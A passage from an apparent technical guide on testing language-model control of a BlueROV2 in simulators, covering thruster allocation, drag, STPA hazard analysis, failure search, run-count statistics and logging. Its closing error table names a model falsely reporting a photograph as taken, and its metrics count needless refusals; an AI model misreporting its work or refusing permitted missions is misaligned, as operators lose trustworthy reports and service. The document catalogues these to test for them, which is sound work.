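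On the right-hand side, τ is the force from the thrusters and τ_tether is the pull of the cable. Propellers take time to change speed, and the response that von Benzon and colleagues use amounts to an average lag of about 0.03 seconds. *Adaptive Integral Sliding Mode Control for Attitude Tracking of Underwater Robots* (2024) leaves this lag out of its controller design, on the grounds that the thrusters respond much faster than the vehicle. That is reasonable for a slow inspection, but with the coefficients above, the forward speed settles within a few tenths of a second, so the lag may affect a controller that makes quick corrections.

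### Sharing the force among eight thrusters

The autopilot calculates the total force needed, then divides it among the thrusters using τ = B·f from the previous section. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) gives the numbers for a BlueROV2 Heavy. Each row below shows the forces and turning moments that one newton from that thruster produces. The last column shows each thruster's output for a forward push of 42 newtons with no turning.

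| Thruster | Surge | Sway | Heave | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Output (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.707 | −0.707 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 | −0.189 | 14.9 |
| T2 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.060 | 0.060 | 0.189 | 14.9 |
| T3 | −0.707 | −0.707 | 0 | 0.060 | −0.060 | 0.189 | −14.9 |
| T4 | −0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | −0.060 | −0.060 | −0.189 | −14.9 |
| T5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.218 | 0.120 | 0 | −7.4 |
| T6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.218 | −0.120 | 0 | 7.4 |
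| T7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.218 | 0.120 | 0 | −7.4 |
| T8 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.218 | −0.120 | 0 | 7.4 |

There are eight unknown outputs and only six equations, so many combinations would produce the same push. A common choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared forces:

f = Bᵀ·(B·Bᵀ)⁻¹·τ

When the vehicle moves forwards, the sideways forces from its four horizontal thrusters, which point at 45 degrees, cancel. These thrusters sit below the centre of mass, so their push tips the nose up with a moment of 3.6 newton-metres, nearly three times what buoyancy can counter. The vertical thrusters therefore have to run too, with the front pair pushing down and the rear pair pushing up. The standard six-thruster BlueROV2 can't do this because it can't control pitch.

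The signs in such a table must follow the same convention in the autopilot and the simulator. Von Benzon and colleagues define all four vertical thrusters as pushing the same way for a positive command, whereas here T5 and T8 push the opposite way from T6 and T7. Either convention works if both programs use it. If they use different ones, a dive command makes two thrusters push up and two push down, and the forces cancel exactly. The log then records the language model's dive command but no movement by the vehicle.

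A thruster's force is also not proportional to its input. On the curve that von Benzon and colleagues fitted to measurements, a quarter of full input gives only about 15% of full force. *UNav-Sim* (2023), a simulator built on the Unreal game engine, models force as proportional to input, which would overstate the force at that input by about two-thirds.

### Why timed thrust misses the target

Suppose the language model chooses movements and their durations, and the vehicle has 5 metres left to the foundation. At 0.5 metres per second the model divides distance by speed and requests forward thrust for 10 seconds. In one dimension the equation becomes

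19.9·du/dt = F − 13.7·u − 141·u·|u|

where 19.9 kilograms is the mass plus the added mass. Holding 0.5 metres per second takes a thrust F of 42 newtons. The vehicle starts from rest, so it loses about 9 centimetres while it gathers speed. When the thrust ends, it coasts for a further

(19.9/141)·ln(1 + 141·0.5/13.7) ≈ 0.26 metres

The vehicle comes to rest at about 5.17 metres, 17 centimetres too far. A single overshoot of this size hardly matters, but it is nearly the same for short and long movements. A one-second step meant to cover half a metre covers 67 centimetres. A model that moves the vehicle towards the foundation in ten such steps, without measuring its position in between, brings it 1.7 metres too close.

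A wrong drag coefficient causes a far larger error. In *AquaChat++*, which extends *AquaChat* to several ROVs, Akram and colleagues list a quadratic drag coefficient of 18.18 for forward motion, while von Benzon and colleagues give 141. Akram and colleagues model a lighter BlueROV2, but that can't explain a factor of nearly eight. With 18.18 and everything else unchanged, the same 10 seconds of thrust would carry the vehicle about 12 metres. It isn't clear which figure is more accurate for a given vehicle. Von Benzon and colleagues measured theirs in a small pool with a tether attached, which may have raised it.

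If a current flows against the vehicle at 0.2 metres per second, the same thrust moves it only about 3 metres towards the foundation before it drifts back. Maintaining 0.5 metres per second over the seabed against this current would take 79 newtons, close to the vehicle's limit of 85.

If the thrusters only hold depth and heading, the vehicle soon moves with the water, and in 60 seconds it drifts

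0.2 × 60 = 12 metres

The vehicle's inertia reduces the drift by only 16 centimetres. An autopilot that measures speed over the seabed with a DVL can cancel the drift using about a tenth of the available forward thrust, but depth and compass readings won't reveal it. GPT-4's longest planning time in *AquaChat*, 47.7 seconds, would allow more than 9 metres of drift. Some simulations pause while the language model generates its answer, which removes the drift. For a fair test, the simulated clock has to keep running at normal speed.

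How much this matters depends on what the language model may command. If it sets durations, drag and current determine where the vehicle ends up. If it sets a target position and the autopilot can measure position, feedback removes most of the error, and a wrong drag coefficient mainly affects timing and limits. A wrong coefficient can still give misleading results. With a drag coefficient of 18.18, the simulated vehicle could hold its place in a current of 1 metre per second, but with 141 its top speed is about 0.7 metres per second, and the current would carry it away.

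### Gazebo with a real autopilot

In the software-in-the-loop set-up described earlier, Gazebo computes how rigid bodies move and collide, and generates readings for common sensors. Plugins, add-on programs that Gazebo loads, supply the forces from the water and the thrusters. The autopilot is PX4 or ArduPilot, another widely used open-source program. In each cycle, a thruster plugin turns the autopilot's eight motor signals into forces, a hydrodynamics plugin applies the effects of drag and added mass, and Gazebo computes the vehicle's motion over one small time step.

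Grimaldi, Cieślak and colleagues (2025), who develop a competing simulator, criticise Gazebo in *Stonefish* for its lack of native hydrodynamics and its poor rendering. The hydrodynamics criticism applies to Gazebo's core physics engine more than to the whole package. In *Gazebo Community meeting*, a 2022 forum discussion, one participant pointed to an example world in the newer Gazebo that already had thrusters and hydrodynamics.

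Developers no longer have to assemble all of this, because the simulated BlueROV2 from *Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots* is now part of the official PX4 software. The model has the weight and volume of the paper's modified vehicle, which carries an extra tube of electronics and has a net upward force of about half a newton. Its drag and added mass are the figures that von Benzon and colleagues published for a vehicle without the tube. In a tank test, the physical vehicle docked 7 centimetres from its target. This is a weak test of the drag figures, because the drag is only about 3 newtons at the docking speed of 0.1 metres per second and the controller was correcting the vehicle's position throughout.

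Angler is a system for small vehicles with arms, and it works with ArduPilot. *Underwater Robotic Simulators Review for Autonomous System Development* (Aldhaheri, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Angler runs the same code in Gazebo and on the real vehicle, and that it held position to within a metre.

The water is the crudest part of such a set-up. The usual model applies one steady current to the whole vehicle and leaves out the wake and swirling flow around the foundation. Simulators often omit the tether too. When von Benzon and colleagues simulated a BlueROV2 inspecting a foundation 6 metres wide, with 35 metres of tether in a current of 0.3 metres per second, the tether pulled with an average force of about 20 newtons in each horizontal direction. That is roughly a quarter of the available thrust, and more than the 17 newtons of drag on a stationary hull in the same current. An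 ROV that easily holds its position in a simulator without a tether may fail to do so with one.

Many older papers and tutorials use software that a new project should avoid. Gazebo Classic, the original version of the simulator, lost official support in January 2025, and ROS 1 lost it in May 2025. UUV Simulator, a package that added underwater vehicles to Gazebo Classic, appears to be dormant, though the evidence is indirect. ROS Index's *RexROV 2* page gives June 2020 as the last update of a companion vehicle model. DAVE, which grew out of UUV Simulator and concentrates on underwater arms, is in a better position because its developers have been moving it to ROS 2 and the newer Gazebo. Aldhaheri and colleagues still listed it as ROS 1 software in April 2025, so anyone who needs its sonar or arm models should check how much of the move is complete.

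### Stonefish and HoloOcean 2.0

Aldhaheri and colleagues compared five open-source simulators and surveyed more than 240 studies that cite them. They rate Stonefish and HoloOcean as high-fidelity for perception tasks and DAVE as moderate. Their review compares features and published uses but does not measure accuracy. Most of the detail below comes from the simulators' own developers. The HoloOcean column is based on *A Preview of HoloOcean 2.0* (Romrell, Austin and colleagues, 2025), and later releases may have filled some of the gaps.

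| | Gazebo with plugins | Stonefish | HoloOcean 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Fossen's equation for the whole vehicle | Water forces on each triangle of the hull's surface; five models of thruster motion | Fossen's equation for torpedo-shaped AUVs; the version for hovering vehicles was in development |
| Currents | Usually one steady current | Local currents that can turn the vehicle | Set separately for each vehicle; a shared current was in testing |
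| Sonar | Mostly from add-ons such as DAVE | Imaging sonar with noise, echoes that linger and ghosting | Several types, from a stored map of the scene |
| Cameras | Basic rendering | Realistic rendering, including murky water | The most realistic lighting, from Unreal Engine 5.3 |
| Speed | Around real time on an ordinary computer | Aims at real time; can run without graphics, but then loses cameras and waves | Depends heavily on the sonar |
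| ROS 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a bridge |
| Good for finding | Wrong units, signs, order of steps and autopilot modes; steady drift | The effects of uneven currents, tether pull and noisy sonar | Misread images and sonar |
| Likely to miss | Errors caused by murky images or swirling water | Errors caused by rough seas | Handling errors of a hovering ROV; effects of waves |

Near a structure, it matters that Stonefish does not apply a current at a single point on the vehicle. When a vehicle enters a local current nose first, the current pushes on the nose before it reaches the tail, and the vehicle turns. A simulator that applied the current at a single point would only push the vehicle sideways. In the turbine example, the turn could swing the camera away from the foundation while the position still looked correct. Stonefish also delays acoustic messages by the speed of sound and can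 block them behind obstacles, so a developer can test what happens when a command arrives late or not at all. Its simulated sonar calls for more caution, because Grimaldi and colleagues chose the noise settings to make the images closely resemble those of one commercial sonar and report no numerical comparison.

HoloOcean 2.0 includes a BlueROV2, but the preview did not yet have Fossen dynamics for hovering vehicles. The original HoloOcean, on which *OceanChat* built its simulator, used the Unreal game engine's physics, which *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean* (2025) describes as medium-fidelity. Users can write better dynamics themselves. Without them, a result for a hovering ROV is better evidence of what the language model recognised than of how the vehicle moved.

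The sonar in HoloOcean can also mislead because, to save time, it reads from a stored map of the scene that leaves out objects a script adds later. If a test script adds the turbine foundation this way, it will appear in the camera image but not in the sonar data, and a language model that relies on sonar will report open water. Romrell and colleagues have written a replacement that traces each sound ray directly and detects added objects. To simulate 17 seconds with a simple echo sounder, the old method took 178 seconds on the first run and 28 on later ones, while the new method took 6. They had tested it only on that sensor and planned to extend it to the others.

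Reviews in this field go out of date quickly and sometimes contradict each other. *SMaRCSim* (June 2025) stated that Stonefish did not support ROS 2, although Grimaldi and colleagues had described a ROS 2 package four months earlier. Checking the project's code repository will settle such a question faster than reading a paper.

For a BlueROV2 at a turbine foundation, Gazebo with PX4 is a sensible place to start, since most early faults are in the wrappers and the order of commands. Stonefish seems better for simulating the approach to the structure. A developer who uses both can rerun a failed mission in the other simulator. If the mission fails in only one, the cause may be the simulated water.

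### Using a language model to build the scene

*ChatSim* let a language model steer a simulated robot and was an early attempt to have the model set up the robot's surroundings too. Palnitkar and colleagues gave ChatGPT functions for adding and deleting objects in Blender, a 3D graphics program. When a user asked for ten oysters in a circle of radius 3 around the origin, the model called the adding function ten times with suitable coordinates. Users could also change the water's colour and murkiness. The paper shows four demonstrations but reports no success rates.

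*ChatSim* moves the robot by changing its coordinates, so the robot's path around a circle was a series of small jumps between computed points. The simulation also stops while it waits for an instruction, so nothing can drift during the wait.

The idea is still useful for producing many varied scenes quickly, as long as ordinary code checks the result, because a mistake such as making a foundation 8 centimetres wide instead of 8 metres would make any approach look safe. If the variation only needs to be random, a script can place the objects without a language model, as Romrell and colleagues have shown with Unreal.

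### Checking the simulator before judging the language model

A developer can test the simulated vehicle with the language model switched off, and should begin by running each thruster alone, then sending simple commands to dive, move forwards and turn. These tests take minutes and expose the sign errors described earlier.

To model drag, Von Benzon and colleagues ran the real vehicle in one direction at a time, at constant inputs from 20% to 100% in steps of 10%. They ran each test twice, fitted the drag coefficients to one run and compared the model's steady speeds with those from the other. The errors reached about 10% forwards and sideways, 12% in turning and 15% in slow vertical motion. Those are good results for a low-cost vehicle, but a 10% error in speed is still half a metre on a 5-metre leg of timed thrust. A simulator that uses their coefficients should settle at 0.5 metres per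 second under 42 newtons of thrust and at about 0.73 under 85. If it doesn't, the software is applying the coefficients wrongly. If it does but the real vehicle behaves differently, the coefficients need measuring again.

A sudden change of thrust tests the added mass. If the thrust stops while the simulated vehicle is moving at 0.5 metres per second, the vehicle should coast for 26 centimetres. If it coasts for only 17, the simulator probably omits the added mass. The published added-mass values are estimates from a method with typical errors of 10 to 20% for straight motion and 30 to 100% for rotation. The BlueROV2 Heavy also falls outside the range of shapes the method is meant for, so a developer should not expect the simulated turns to match the real ones closely. Repeating the coasting test with half the time step should give the same distance. *A Unified Dynamics Framework* uses a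 step of 0.05 seconds, which is rather long for a vehicle that responds in about a tenth of a second at full speed.

To check buoyancy, the developer stops all the thrusters and watches the depth, because even a small error matters. *Trajectory tracking control of a Remotely Operated Underwater Vehicle* (2024) gives the same vehicle a volume of 13.5 litres instead of 13.4, which makes it exactly neutral in fresh water. With 13.4 litres, it sinks about 1.5 metres in a minute. Someone reading a mission log could easily mistake this for the language model failing to hold depth. The water density should also match the place where the vehicle will work, since the 13.4-litre vehicle would rise about 3 metres a minute in the sea.

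For the sensors, a recording from the real vehicle at rest shows how much each reading scatters and wanders. The simulated sensor should do the same, with the same delay and update rate. Von Benzon and colleagues list a delay of 0.1 seconds for the DVL and 1.2 seconds for an acoustic positioning system that updates four times a second. At half a metre per second, the acoustic position is 60 centimetres out of date when it arrives. Many simulators add only independent random noise, which averages out over time, whereas real errors often persist for a while. A common model for an error n that fades over a time T is

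dn/dt = −n/T + w

where w is random noise. Aldhaheri and colleagues print the first term as −1/T, probably by mistake, and a simulated sensor that copied their version would drift away without limit.

The last check is to run a complete mission from a script that a person has written by hand, using the same tool calls as the language model. If the script cannot photograph the north side of the foundation, the fault is in a layer below the language model, and the language model's own failures prove nothing about it. If the script succeeds every time, the developer can repeat it with drag 20% higher and lower, with a current from each direction and with different sensor noise. Grimaldi and colleagues warn that the default physics engine in Unreal gives slightly different results on each run, so some repeats should keep all settings the same. Under any conditions where the script starts to fail,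 the simulator no longer gives a fair test of the language model. The script is also a useful baseline, because a language model that only matches it on a fixed scene has not yet shown any advantage over a list of commands.

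## Designing trials from the hazards

It is better to design simulation trials around the harm a command could do than around ordinary missions. Ordinary missions rarely contain the situations in which a command does harm, so counting how many the language model completes would reveal little about safety. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers list the losses they want to prevent and work back to the commands that could cause them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe commands, and work out why they might occur.

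### From losses to limits

A loss is anything the people involved would find unacceptable. For the turbine inspection, the list might include an injured diver, a damaged or missing vehicle, a damaged foundation, harm to wildlife and a failed inspection. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions, such as "The vehicle is less than 1 metre from the foundation". A strong current doesn't count as a hazard because the developer cannot control it, and a DVL fault doesn't because it is a possible cause of a hazard. The handbook advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it leaves the dangerous condition undefined, and suggests regrouping any list of more than about seven to ten hazards.

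Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a constraint, and adding a numerical limit makes the constraint testable. The limits below are examples, and each site needs its own.

| Hazard | Possible losses | Limit to test |
|---|---|---|
| H1: Vehicle too close to the structure | Damaged vehicle or foundation | Stay at least 1 metre away |
| H2: Vehicle too close to a diver or large animal | Injury, harm to wildlife | Stay at least 3 metres away |
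| H3: Tether caught on the structure | Lost vehicle, failed inspection | Tether never passes more than halfway round anything |
| H4: Nobody can locate or recall the vehicle | Lost vehicle | Start to surface within 50 seconds of a low-battery warning |
| H5: Vehicle near the surface beneath a moving boat | Damaged vehicle or boat | Stay below 3 metres until the operator confirms a clear surface |

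The control structure is a diagram of who commands what and which measurements come back. Here, commands run from the operator through the language model, the wrappers and the autopilot to the thrusters. Each arrow needs a specific label, such as "target depth" instead of "command". Drawing the diagram can expose gaps. For example, if no arrow carries the tether's position to the model, the model cannot avoid H3, and other software or a person must do it.

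### Four ways for "ascend" to be unsafe

The third step takes each command in the diagram and looks for contexts in which it leads to a hazard.

| Case | Example for "ascend" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The model continues the inspection after the low-battery warning | H4 |
| Given when unsafe | The model sends the vehicle up while a diver is directly above it | H2 |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The model sends the vehicle up before moving it out from under an overhanging beam | H1, H3 |
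| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The vehicle stops 2 metres down, where radio does not work, or rises past its intended depth into the path of a boat | H4, H5 |

The handbook writes each unsafe command as a sentence with five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. An example is "The language model provides 'ascend' while a diver is directly above the vehicle [H2]." The context is the most important part, because ascending is harmless on most dives. The category "given when unsafe" also includes commands with wrong values. In the handbook's example of an aircraft's automatic brake, this category includes braking too weakly or on one side. For the vehicle, the equivalent is a call to set_depth with the wrong number.

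A trial that tests whether a command to surface arrives too late needs a time limit. A vehicle at a depth of 10 metres that rises at 0.25 metres per second takes 40 seconds to surface. If the battery can run the thrusters for 90 seconds after the warning, the command must arrive within 50 seconds of the warning. The slowest of GPT-4's plans in *AquaChat* would leave about two seconds to spare.

The fourth case applies only to commands that continue over time. If the model calls set_depth(0), the autopilot controls when the ascent stops, so the risk of stopping early moves to the autopilot. The model may also need a command to cancel the ascent, which would need the same four-case analysis.

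An unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, such as an operator who approves every call, because in the worst case the operator is looking at another screen. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies the method to a neural-network controller and treats feedback as potentially unsafe in the same ways as commands. For example, it would be unsafe for a wrapper to return "surface reached" while the vehicle is still rising, because the model may start the next movement too early.

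In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes. The model may choose the wrong command because a depth reading has frozen, or it may choose the right command but the command may never arrive. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) gives 60 such loss scenarios for UNDERSEA, a simulated underwater vehicle that changes its own speed and sensor settings. In one, the software works from an inaccurate speed and picks a speed and sensors that do not suit each other. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, observes that newcomers may get stuck at this step and proposes a formal structure that also helps reviewers find gaps. A simple way to start is to take each arrow in the diagram and consider what would happen if its information were wrong, late or missing.

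### From unsafe commands to test scenarios

Each cause suggests something to vary in the simulator. The table gives three values for each of seven factors.

| Factor | Values to try | Unsafe "ascend" it might provoke |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Surface now", "Come up a bit", "Come up when you're done" | Rising to the surface when the operator meant 2 metres |
| Start position | Open water, beside the foundation, under a beam | Rising into the beam |
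| Current | 0, 0.3 and 0.6 metres per second | Drifting into the foundation on the way up |
| Visibility | 10, 3 and 0.5 metres | Rising towards an unseen diver |
| Sensor fault | None, DVL loses the seabed, depth reading freezes | Stopping too soon or too late |
| Message loss | None, one message in five, no link for a minute | Waiting for a reply while the battery drains |
| Feasibility | Possible, partly possible, impossible | Attempting an ascent with no clear route |

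These values give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. A standard statistical design can cover every pair of values in 18 runs, which makes a good first pass. But it would miss many failures that require three conditions at once, including some of the combinations of minor faults that Celi and colleagues describe. The developer should therefore draw combinations at random after the first pass.

*USIM and U0* (2025) describes a simulated underwater benchmark with 700 trials of 20 tasks, using random positions for the robot, obstacles, targets and waypoints. Each task has a time limit of 180 to 450 seconds and a physical test of success. For grasping, the robot must still be holding the object three seconds after moving it. *AquaWAM* (2026) reuses the benchmark and makes the DVL lose the seabed partway through every trial, 8 seconds into a transit or 40 seconds into an inspection. This is harder than starting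 without a DVL, because the system must detect the change. But the loss always comes at a fixed time and is permanent, whereas at sea the DVL may drop out briefly and return. A developer should vary both the timing and the length of the fault.

A second simulated vehicle can stand in for a moving obstacle, such as a boat overhead. The Gazebo set-up in *Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots* can launch several vehicles, each with its own PX4 autopilot.

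Some scenarios should be ones the vehicle is certain to fail. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2023) included such cases to check that its software raised an error. In one of them, a 30-mile-an-hour wind blew the simulated drone into a lake. The platform also varied the wind speed for a single requirement to find the drone's operating limit. For a BlueROV2 Heavy, which has a top speed of about 0.73 metres per second, a developer could raise the current in small steps from zero to 1 metre per second. If the scoring program reports that the vehicle held its position at 1 metre per second, the program is wrong.

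### Automated search for failures

Random scenarios are mostly easy ones, so a developer can have a program search for the hard ones. This technique, called falsification, needs a limit that software can check. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) writes its requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time. In that notation, "stay at least 1 metre from the structure" becomes

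G[0,T] (d(t) ≥ 1)

where d is the distance in metres and G means "at every moment" from the start to time T. The safety margin of a run, called its robustness, is

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 1)

With a limit of 1 metre, a run with a closest approach of 1.4 metres has a margin ρ of 0.4, and one that comes within 0.8 metres has a margin of −0.2, which breaks the limit. The search program simulates a few scenarios, changes the start position or the direction of the current, and keeps the changes that reduce ρ. It stops when ρ falls below zero or it has used its allotted runs. The search relies on the margin because a pass-or-fail result would not show whether a change had brought the robot closer to breaking the limit.

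A vehicle can comply with the 1-metre limit by never leaving its launch point. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) addresses this problem by reporting how often a rule applied and how often the vessel complied when it did. An underwater test could similarly count only runs in which the vehicle came within, say, 5 metres of the foundation.

Tests of drones suggest that a guided search can find more near-collisions per simulation than random generation. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, looked for near-collisions by a simulated drone that used PX4's obstacle-avoidance software. Each scenario had two box-shaped obstacles, and a flight counted as critical if the drone came within 1.5 metres of one. A constrained random generator produced 2,716 scenarios, of which 265 (about 10%) were critical.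 The researchers trained a small neural network on these results to predict the closest approach, used it to screen new scenarios, and simulated only the most promising. Of 900 such simulations, 42% were critical.

The two results are not exactly comparable, because the random scenarios all used one straight flight while the guided search used three other missions. But the mission most like the straight flight had the highest share, 49%, so most of the gain is probably real. The network's typical error on the three missions was 0.7 to 1.5 metres, which is small enough for choosing what to simulate but far too large for the network to replace the simulation. Different obstacle layouts also tended to produce similar flight paths, so a long list of failures may contain only a few distinct faults.

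A simplified simulator can do the same screening. The one in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) runs about ten times faster than the full simulation, which can take several minutes per flight. For an underwater vehicle, the one-dimensional equation of motion from the previous section could rule out many harmless combinations of thrust and current.

A language model complicates the search because its output can vary from run to run. If the model plans before the dive without sensor data, the developer can save one plan for each wording of the instruction and replay it under hundreds of currents and start positions. If the model reads sensors during the mission, it has to generate new output for every run. Wording is also harder to search than current because it can't be changed in small, measured steps. The developer can instead draw from a list of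 paraphrases that a person has checked for equivalent meaning.

The limits should cover more than collisions. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) notes that most scenario-based testing has focused on collision avoidance. The low-battery limit for H4 can use the same method, with a margin of 50 seconds minus the actual delay.

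The failure rate in a search designed to find failures is not an estimate of how often the vehicle will fail. The scenarios that caused failures are best kept as permanent tests, separate from the random runs used to estimate reliability.

### Measuring more than success

Suppose two systems each attempt 100 missions, of which 80 are possible and 20 are not. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | System A | System B |
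|---|---|---|
| Possible missions completed | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Missions that broke the 1-metre limit | 0 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Closest approach in any mission | 1.3 metres | 0.2 metres |
| Human corrections | 4 in 100 missions | 31 in 100 missions |
| Impossible missions correctly refused or aborted | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Possible missions needlessly refused | 7 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Both systems have a success rate of 90%, but only System A is close to ready for tank testing. The last row prevents a system from scoring well by refusing everything. Testers should also count refusals before the dive separately from aborts during it, because an abort can leave the vehicle in an awkward place.

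Language models can produce plans that complete the task and still do damage. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) examined plans for kitchen tasks and looked for latent failures, which do not stop the plan but spoil its result or cause harm. Up to 56% of plans contained one, and most of these failures had irreversible consequences. Underwater missions have the same problem, though perhaps not at the same rate. For example, a vehicle can loop its tether round the foundation and still photograph the north side perfectly. A distance score, such as the one in the underwater benchmark OceanGym, would miss the looped tether if it recorded only how close the vehicle finished to its target.

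Headline success rates can also be misleading. In *Embodied at Sea* (2026), the best learned controller for a BlueROV2 with a gripper had a 93.3% success rate in a pool, but this includes partial successes. In the benchmark that *AquaWAM* uses, 480 of the 700 trials involve grasping and 160 involve navigation, so a model could fail every navigation trial and still score 77%. *AquaWAM* avoids this problem by also reporting results for each family of tasks.

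*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends separating assisted successes from unassisted ones and giving the unit for any rate of human intervention, such as corrections per hour. If an operator stops the vehicle half a metre from the foundation and the mission then succeeds, the record should include a limit violation, a correction and an assisted success.

A safety test should judge closest approach by the worst run rather than the average. Shrinah and colleagues simulated each selected scenario three times, because the simulator's results varied, and averaged the three clearances. That suited their purpose, which was a competition between test generators. In a safety test, however, clearances of 0.9, 1.9 and 2.0 metres would average 1.6 and pass a 1.5-metre minimum, even though one flight broke it.

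### How many runs are enough

If a system has a true success rate p, the chance that it succeeds in n independent runs out of n is pⁿ. The exact 95% one-sided lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

Ellis and colleagues ran each set-up five times. Five successes in five runs support a success rate of only about 55%. Ten out of ten support 74%, and 50 out of 50 support 94%. To show a failure rate below 1%, a developer needs 299 runs without a failure, which take about 25 hours at five minutes each on one simulator running in real time. A test that permits one failure needs 473 runs. The developer has to choose the number of runs and the permitted failures in advance, because adding runs after a bad result until the total looks acceptable weakens the guarantee.

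Other methods give slightly different figures for the same data. For ten successes in ten runs, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a range of 72% to 100% using the Wilson interval, a two-sided approximation, while the exact two-sided lower bound is 69%. A reported result should therefore include the method used and the number of runs.

Each measure also needs its own bound. With five separate 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 25%. To be 95% confident in all five together, the developer can allow each a 1% chance of error, which raises the number of runs needed from 299 to 459.

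These calculations assume independent runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) meets this condition by resetting the simulator before each run and drawing a new starting state and new disturbances. Fifty repeats of one mission with the same start and current differ mainly in the model's choice of tokens. If the temperature is zero and every seed is fixed, all 50 runs may give the same result.

Partial repetition has a milder effect. If m runs share each scenario and their outcomes have a correlation r, n runs are worth roughly

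n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent ones. With ten scenarios, five runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, 50 runs are worth about 17. Fifty successes would then support a rate of roughly 84%, where independent runs would support 94%. Repeats are useful for finding out how much the model's output varies, but to estimate reliability it is better to use a new scenario for every run.

A set of 299 independent scenarios covers only the conditions that the developer chose to simulate. If the currents came from a calm week, or the simulator leaves out the wake behind the foundation, more runs will make the estimate more precise but no closer to the robot's performance at sea. The developer should sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur at the site, using measurements where possible. Rare but dangerous conditions should be reported separately, because an average over 299 runs may include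 only two or three with strong currents.

### Records, baselines and retests

A later run can be compared with an earlier one only if the developer knows what changed in between.

| What to fix and record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, or a checksum of the model file | A provider may change the model behind an unchanged name |
| Full prompt, tool list and any retrieved documents | A small edit can change the plan |
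| Temperature, other sampling settings and output limit | These affect how much the output varies and where it stops |
| Random seeds for the scenario, simulator and model | They help to reproduce a failure, though a hosted model may still vary |
| Simulator build, time step and vehicle coefficients | A changed drag value can turn a miss into a collision |
| Autopilot and wrapper versions | A sign or unit may differ between versions |
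| Every output and command, with its time | The developer can replay the mission without the model |

Shrinah and colleagues recorded the exact code revision of their test software and published their data and code. Saved outputs matter even more for a hosted language model, because the provider may withdraw it before anyone repeats the experiment.

Testers should also run the same scenarios with a conventional planner, such as the rule-based one that Akram and colleagues used. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) explains how to make such a paired comparison. Only scenarios that one system completes and the other fails affect the measured difference between them. Pairing prevents one system from looking better because it got easier scenarios.

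Small samples can easily mislead when trials are not paired. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares one robot controller that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials with another that succeeded in 11 of 17. The success rates are 83% and 65%, but the ranges of plausible true rates overlap considerably. The results should include both rates as well as the comparison between them. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) points out that the ratio of two systems' odds of success can be the same for a poor pair as for a good one. The ratio is about 3 for success rates of 50% and 75%, and also for 97% and 99%.

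After any update to the language model, or any new prompt, tool or wrapper, the earlier runs no longer count towards the 299 because they tested a different system. The developer can start retesting with the saved failures and the impossible requests, which takes little time and may be enough to reject the new version. If it passes, the developer can run both versions on the same random scenarios.

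Suppose the old and new versions of a system run the same 100 scenarios, and only the new version succeeds in 12 of them and only the old version in 3. The update raises the success rate by nine percentage points, but if the three new failures are collisions, the new version should not go on the vehicle. The developer should use new scenarios for the final estimate of the success rate, because repeated changes to the prompt can overfit the system to the old ones. A provider may also update a hosted model without notice, so the developer should choose a dated version where one exists and rerun a small fixed set of tests before each day's work.

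## Finding errors in plans and commands

After a failed trial, the developer has to work out from the log which part of the system went wrong. Often it is not the language model. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), a household service robot had a correct plan for all ten of its tasks but completed only six. The other four failed in execution for reasons that a better prompt would not have fixed, such as the robot not recognising a person, or carrying out a step from the wrong place because its position estimate had drifted.

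The log therefore needs an entry for every stage: the model's raw text, the call that the wrapper extracted from it, the decision to allow or block that call, the message to the autopilot, and the vehicle's measured response. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes ROS 2 software that records each proposed command before deciding whether to block it. Without such a record, a model that made fifty mistakes, all caught by the checks, would look as reliable as one that made none.

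### Eight kinds of error

| Error | What the log contains | Turbine example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | Text, but no call that the wrapper can extract | A paragraph about diving in place of set_depth(10) |
| Invented action | A call to a function that does not exist | scan_anodes() on a vehicle without that function |
| Missing or wrong parameter | A real function with an absent, malformed or false input | set_depth("ten"), or inspect(foundation, south) |
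| Wrong order | A valid call before its precondition holds | take_photo before go_to |
| Repeated call | The same function and inputs after a failure, with nothing changed | go_to, again and again, for a point that the wrapper has blocked |
| False report of completion | A message of success that the measurements contradict | "Photograph taken", but no new image file |
| Overconfidence about the vehicle | A plan that needs equipment the vehicle lacks | Testing anodes without an arm |
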